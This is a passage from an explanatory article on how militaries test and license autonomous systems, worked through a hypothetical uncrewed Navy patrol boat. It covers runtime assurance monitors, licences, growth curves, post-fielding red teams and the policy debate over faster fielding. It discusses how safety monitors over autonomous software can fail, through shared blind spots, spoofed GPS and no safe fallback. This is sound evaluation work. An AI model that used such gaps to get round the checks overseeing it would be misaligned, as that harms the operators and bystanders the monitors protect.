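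The framework does not set pass marks either. For each system, developers have to establish how reviewers will judge performance and risks. One official might accept a 31 per cent upper bound for kayaks because the boat will patrol a closed military harbour, and another might reject it. They can use an assurance case to see exactly what they disagree about, but they still have to decide how much risk to accept.

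### Runtime assurance

If the evidence about the autonomous software is too weak to support fielding it, engineers can add runtime assurance. This requires a monitor, a rule for when to switch control away from the software, and a simple backup controller that takes over.

The switching rule has to leave the backup enough room to act. Suppose the patrol boat is travelling at 20 knots towards a ship that is approaching head-on at 10 knots, and the backup controller stops the boat. The boat takes two seconds to respond and another 100 metres to stop. The monitor must switch when the vessels are this far apart:

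200 m limit + 21 m during the delay + 100 m while stopping + 110 m travelled by the ship = 431 m.

Weaker evidence about the main software is acceptable because the boat does something unsafe only if both the main software and the monitor fail. If the main software orders an unsafe course in 1 of every 100 encounters, and the monitor misses 1 in 1,000 of those orders, the boat does something unsafe in 1 of every 100,000 encounters. Showing this with ordinary trials would take about 300,000 encounters without a failure. Testing the two parts separately would take about 299 encounters for the main software and 2,995 unsafe orders for the monitor, again without a failure, but would give slightly less overall confidence. Testers can give the monitor an unsafe order in every trial, so they do not have to wait for the main software to make a mistake.

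The monitor can also stay the same while the main software changes. The Air Current describes the safety system on the X-62A, the modified F-16 in which the Air Force and DARPA tested AI pilots. The safety system checks more than 200 limits. Engineers first proved it in the late 1990s, and its core stayed the same when the Air Force upgraded the aircraft in 2022 to run machine-learning models.

All this depends on validating the monitor. Agte, Santos and Marzolf (2026) show in *Building Trust in Autonomous Systems through an Alternative Test Strategy* how testers can start to validate it separately. Their system is meant to end a missile's test flight if the missile leaves its planned area. In September 2025 they installed it on a crewed NASA aircraft, flew across virtual boundaries and checked that it sent the termination command. It also sent the command after a simulated loss of GPS and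 switched itself off after the aircraft crossed a designated gate. The flight cost less than half as much as similar tests by traditional methods.

Agte and colleagues report that the system passed every test they configured, but it relies on GPS for its position. They tested its response to a simulated loss of the GPS signal, which is easier to detect than a false signal that places the missile safely inside its boundary. A missile may also cross a boundary faster than the test aircraft did, leaving the system less time to respond.

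The calculation for the patrol boat also assumes that the monitor and the main software do not miss the same hazards. If all of the software's errors involve kayaks that their shared radar misses, the boat will break the limit in 1 of every 100 encounters, a thousand times more often than calculated. Testers would not have discovered this if they gave the monitor only unsafe orders involving visible ships. A separate thermal camera would help if it could detect the kayaks that the radar missed, so testers should try the monitor on the cases that the main software got wrong.

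Runtime assurance also fails when the backup has no safe action. In the head-on example, the boat stops with the ship 200 metres away, but if the ship keeps coming, it will reach the boat 39 seconds later. In open water, the backup could turn away instead. In a narrow channel with a ferry close behind, either turning or stopping could cause a collision. The monitor would have to act earlier and keep the boat out of the channel unless the boat had a way out.

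This could stop the boat from patrolling where the Navy needs it. According to the guidebook, working out such a safety boundary and checking it in real time is also a significant challenge. If the boat must enter places with no safe fallback, a monitor is a poor reason to accept weaker evidence about the main software.

Engineers also have to know how often the monitor steps in. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) describes a fault in the Boeing 787's transponder software. Developers had made a check for misaligned data packets part of a routine that corrected them, but nobody set a standard for the new routine or monitored it during testing, so the developers did not know how often packets were misaligned or how long recovery took. A patrol boat's developers would have the same problem if its monitor silently corrected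 the boat's course 50 times a day. In a companion volume, Tate and colleagues add that engineers must verify the monitor and its switching logic by some other method, because there is no other safeguard if they fail.

### Certificates, licences and human pass marks

Officials can also approve the patrol boat for only some of its tasks. In the guidebook's task-based certification, testers divide a mission into tasks and approve each one when the system performs it well enough. They might certify the boat to identify a suspicious craft but not to block its path.

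Tate and colleagues, working at IDA for the Air Force, had already proposed something similar, based on driving licences. A driving licence covers only certain vehicles on public roads, and driving a bus requires a different one. A licence for an autonomous system would specify its missions, its environments and how people will use it. For example, a reconnaissance drone might first get a licence for light winds over flat ground. The next licence could add either stronger winds or obstacles such as trees and power lines. A licence for strong winds among obstacles would require further evidence, because the combination is harder than either condition alone.

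The Navy could field the patrol boat as soon as its limited licence covered useful work, such as patrols in light traffic during daylight. Records from those patrols would then help the boat qualify for night work or heavier traffic. If the boat learned or received an upgrade, testers would have to license it again. If the new licence were narrower, engineers might be able to restore the earlier software.

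The two approaches overlap, but IDA's licences suit a patrol boat better because they specify conditions and supervision as well as tasks. A commander whose boat is certified to follow other vessels also needs to know whether the certificate applies in fog. Either approach depends on someone enforcing its limits when the weather changes or a mission becomes urgent.

The comparison with drivers is limited because an autonomous boat needs a much longer licence test than a person does. An examiner who sees a learner stop for one pedestrian can assume that the learner will also stop for someone in a different coat. But the Institute for Defense Analyses warns that testers of autonomous systems must check explicitly for failures that people avoid through training and common sense.

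Certificates and licences do not specify how well the boat must perform. The guidebook suggests using human performance as a baseline, which gives officials a pass mark they can explain to sailors and the public. However, the Navy may have no human baseline for a task that no crew has done, such as tracking 50 small craft at once.

A human baseline can also require a lot of testing. Suppose a crew breaks the 200-metre limit in 10 of 1,000 encounters and the boat does so in 8. Luck could easily explain the difference. If those were the true failure rates, the crew and the boat would need about 35,000 encounters each for testers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the boat was better. At half an hour per encounter, the crew's tests alone would take two years of continuous running.

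Equal averages can also hide different risks. The crew's ten failures might have ten different causes, while all eight of the boat's failures might involve kayaks, a weakness the whole fleet would share. Officials could reduce this problem by setting a separate human baseline for each set of conditions in a licence.

### Growth curves

A boat that misses its pass mark today may be improving quickly. Testers can measure this by plotting its failures over time and fitting a growth curve, which estimates when the boat will pass. The guidebook suggests tracking major failures, minor failures, losses of control and incorrect decisions.

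One common model, borrowed from reliability engineering, assumes that the total number of failures after *t* hours is

*N*(*t*) = λ*t*^β,

where β is below 1 if the system is improving. Suppose the patrol boat has 20 failures in its first 100 hours and 40 by the end of 400 hours. This gives β = 0.5 and λ = 2, so *N*(*t*) = 2√*t*. The current failure rate is the slope of the curve, 1/√*t*. After 400 hours, that is one failure every 20 hours, half the average rate of one every 10 hours since testing began.

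If the Navy requires no more than one failure every 100 hours, the model predicts that the boat will meet that requirement after 10,000 hours. That would take another 400 days of continuous running, so a programme manager might decide to redesign the software instead of waiting for gradual fixes.

The prediction holds only if engineers keep finding and fixing faults at the same pace. The guidebook warns that most of these models do not account for changes in the environment. If the first 100 hours of testing took place in winter storms and the next 300 in calm summer water, the curve would fall even if nobody had improved the boat. Retraining can also introduce new faults and make the failure rate jump. Testers can guard against both problems by repeating a fixed set of secret scenarios after each update and plotting those results separately.

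### Testing after fielding

The guidebook recommends continuing to test after the armed forces accept a system, partly because many of the most serious failures are very rare. Testers would analyse logs and user reports, run regular exercises, and have red teams try to make the system fail. This costs money and may interrupt operations, and an enemy could exploit leaked data.

A fleet can produce evidence quickly. If 30 patrol boats each meet ten vessels a day, they will have 3,000 encounters in ten days, about as many as one boat could complete in 62 days of trials. But if 1 in 1,000 encounters ends in failure, the fleet would have a failure about every three days, with real ships and people nearby.

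The boats' own logs have the same weakness as the assurance case, because a boat cannot record a near miss with a kayak it never detected. The Navy would need another source of data on near misses, such as shore radar, reports from other crews, or human review of a sample of the boats' video.

Software updates make fielding decisions more urgent. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that AI may need updates within hours or days during a war, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He suggested that specially qualified people in combat units could test some updates, so that the software would not always have to go back to a central facility. A unit could rerun thousands of stored encounters overnight but would have less chance to repeat sea trials. Testing within the unit would suit small, reversible updates better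 than a newly trained camera network.

### The dispute over speed

CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends that developers of autonomous systems work with operators from the start, and that testers get shared, validated simulation tools instead of each project building its own. It also recommends that the Pentagon revise its test-safety policies, because losing an uncrewed vehicle is expensive but does not put a crew aboard at risk.

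This is persuasive where existing rules are meant to protect a crew and the boat has none. Testers could push an uncrewed boat to its limits in rough water and find faults that a cautious trial would miss. They would still have to protect people nearby, such as the captain whose support boat capsized in 2025. Wallin, who wrote the CNAS report, also worries that the Pentagon will slow itself down by using the same process for very different AI systems. Software for personnel records should not need the same tests as a weapon.

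Supporters of early fielding want to learn more from using systems in the field. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for "rapid iteration where failure accelerates learning and improvement", as quoted in Thompson's *Autonomous AI acceleration requires hardware design to evolve* (2026). Hegseth has said the Pentagon means to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The leaders of Project Agincourt also wrote that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper", according to MeriTalk.

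The best argument for fielding systems sooner is that no test range can reproduce a war. An enemy will invent tactics that testers did not consider, and commanders in the Pacific and Europe may need different systems. Delay can also endanger sailors, who may have to do dangerous patrols themselves while the Navy spends another year testing an uncrewed boat.

Those who want fuller evidence before a system is fielded can point to weapons that failed troops. In an August 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote that Congress created the operational testing office in 1983 after scandals that included M-16 rifle malfunctions in Vietnam, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), which is about large general-purpose AI models, argues that military AI should meet the same established risk thresholds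 as other safety-critical systems.

Fielding poorly tested systems may not speed up their adoption. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* argues that operators learn to distrust AI models whose failures nobody has mapped, and then avoid them. The article is mainly about generative AI, but the X-62A's safety pilots reacted similarly to manoeuvres they did not trust.

Independent oversight has also shrunk. The GAO found that the operational testing office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 a year later. By February 2026 its list included only 15 of about 110 programmes on one of the Pentagon's faster acquisition routes. The GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortcomings, but Military Times notes that the agency did not identify a case of this. Some programmes had left the list because their testing was complete or the Pentagon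 had cancelled them.

Better records of faults could help settle the dispute. For each serious fault that appears after fielding, investigators could record whether a practical test would have caught it, how long that test would have taken and what harm the fault caused. The case for early fielding is stronger if most faults come from new enemy tactics, but more testing beforehand would probably be worth the delay if most come from old throttle commands or missed kayaks. The 2025 drone boat accidents fit the second pattern because they happened without an enemy, but two accidents are too few to decide the matter.

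The speed of repairs matters just as much. At 300 encounters a day and a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a fault will occur about 54 times if engineers take six months to fix it, but only about twice if they take a week. Early fielding is therefore easiest to justify for unarmed boats with a limited licence, a validated monitor and engineers who can correct faults quickly, and much harder to justify for a weapon whose first failure could kill someone.

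CNAS's proposals are easier to test. The Navy could let some test teams use revised safety rules, then compare how many trials they ran, how many faults they found and whether anyone was hurt. But outsiders might not see the results. Warren and Norcross complained that the Pentagon had started to classify the testing office's reports on weapons.
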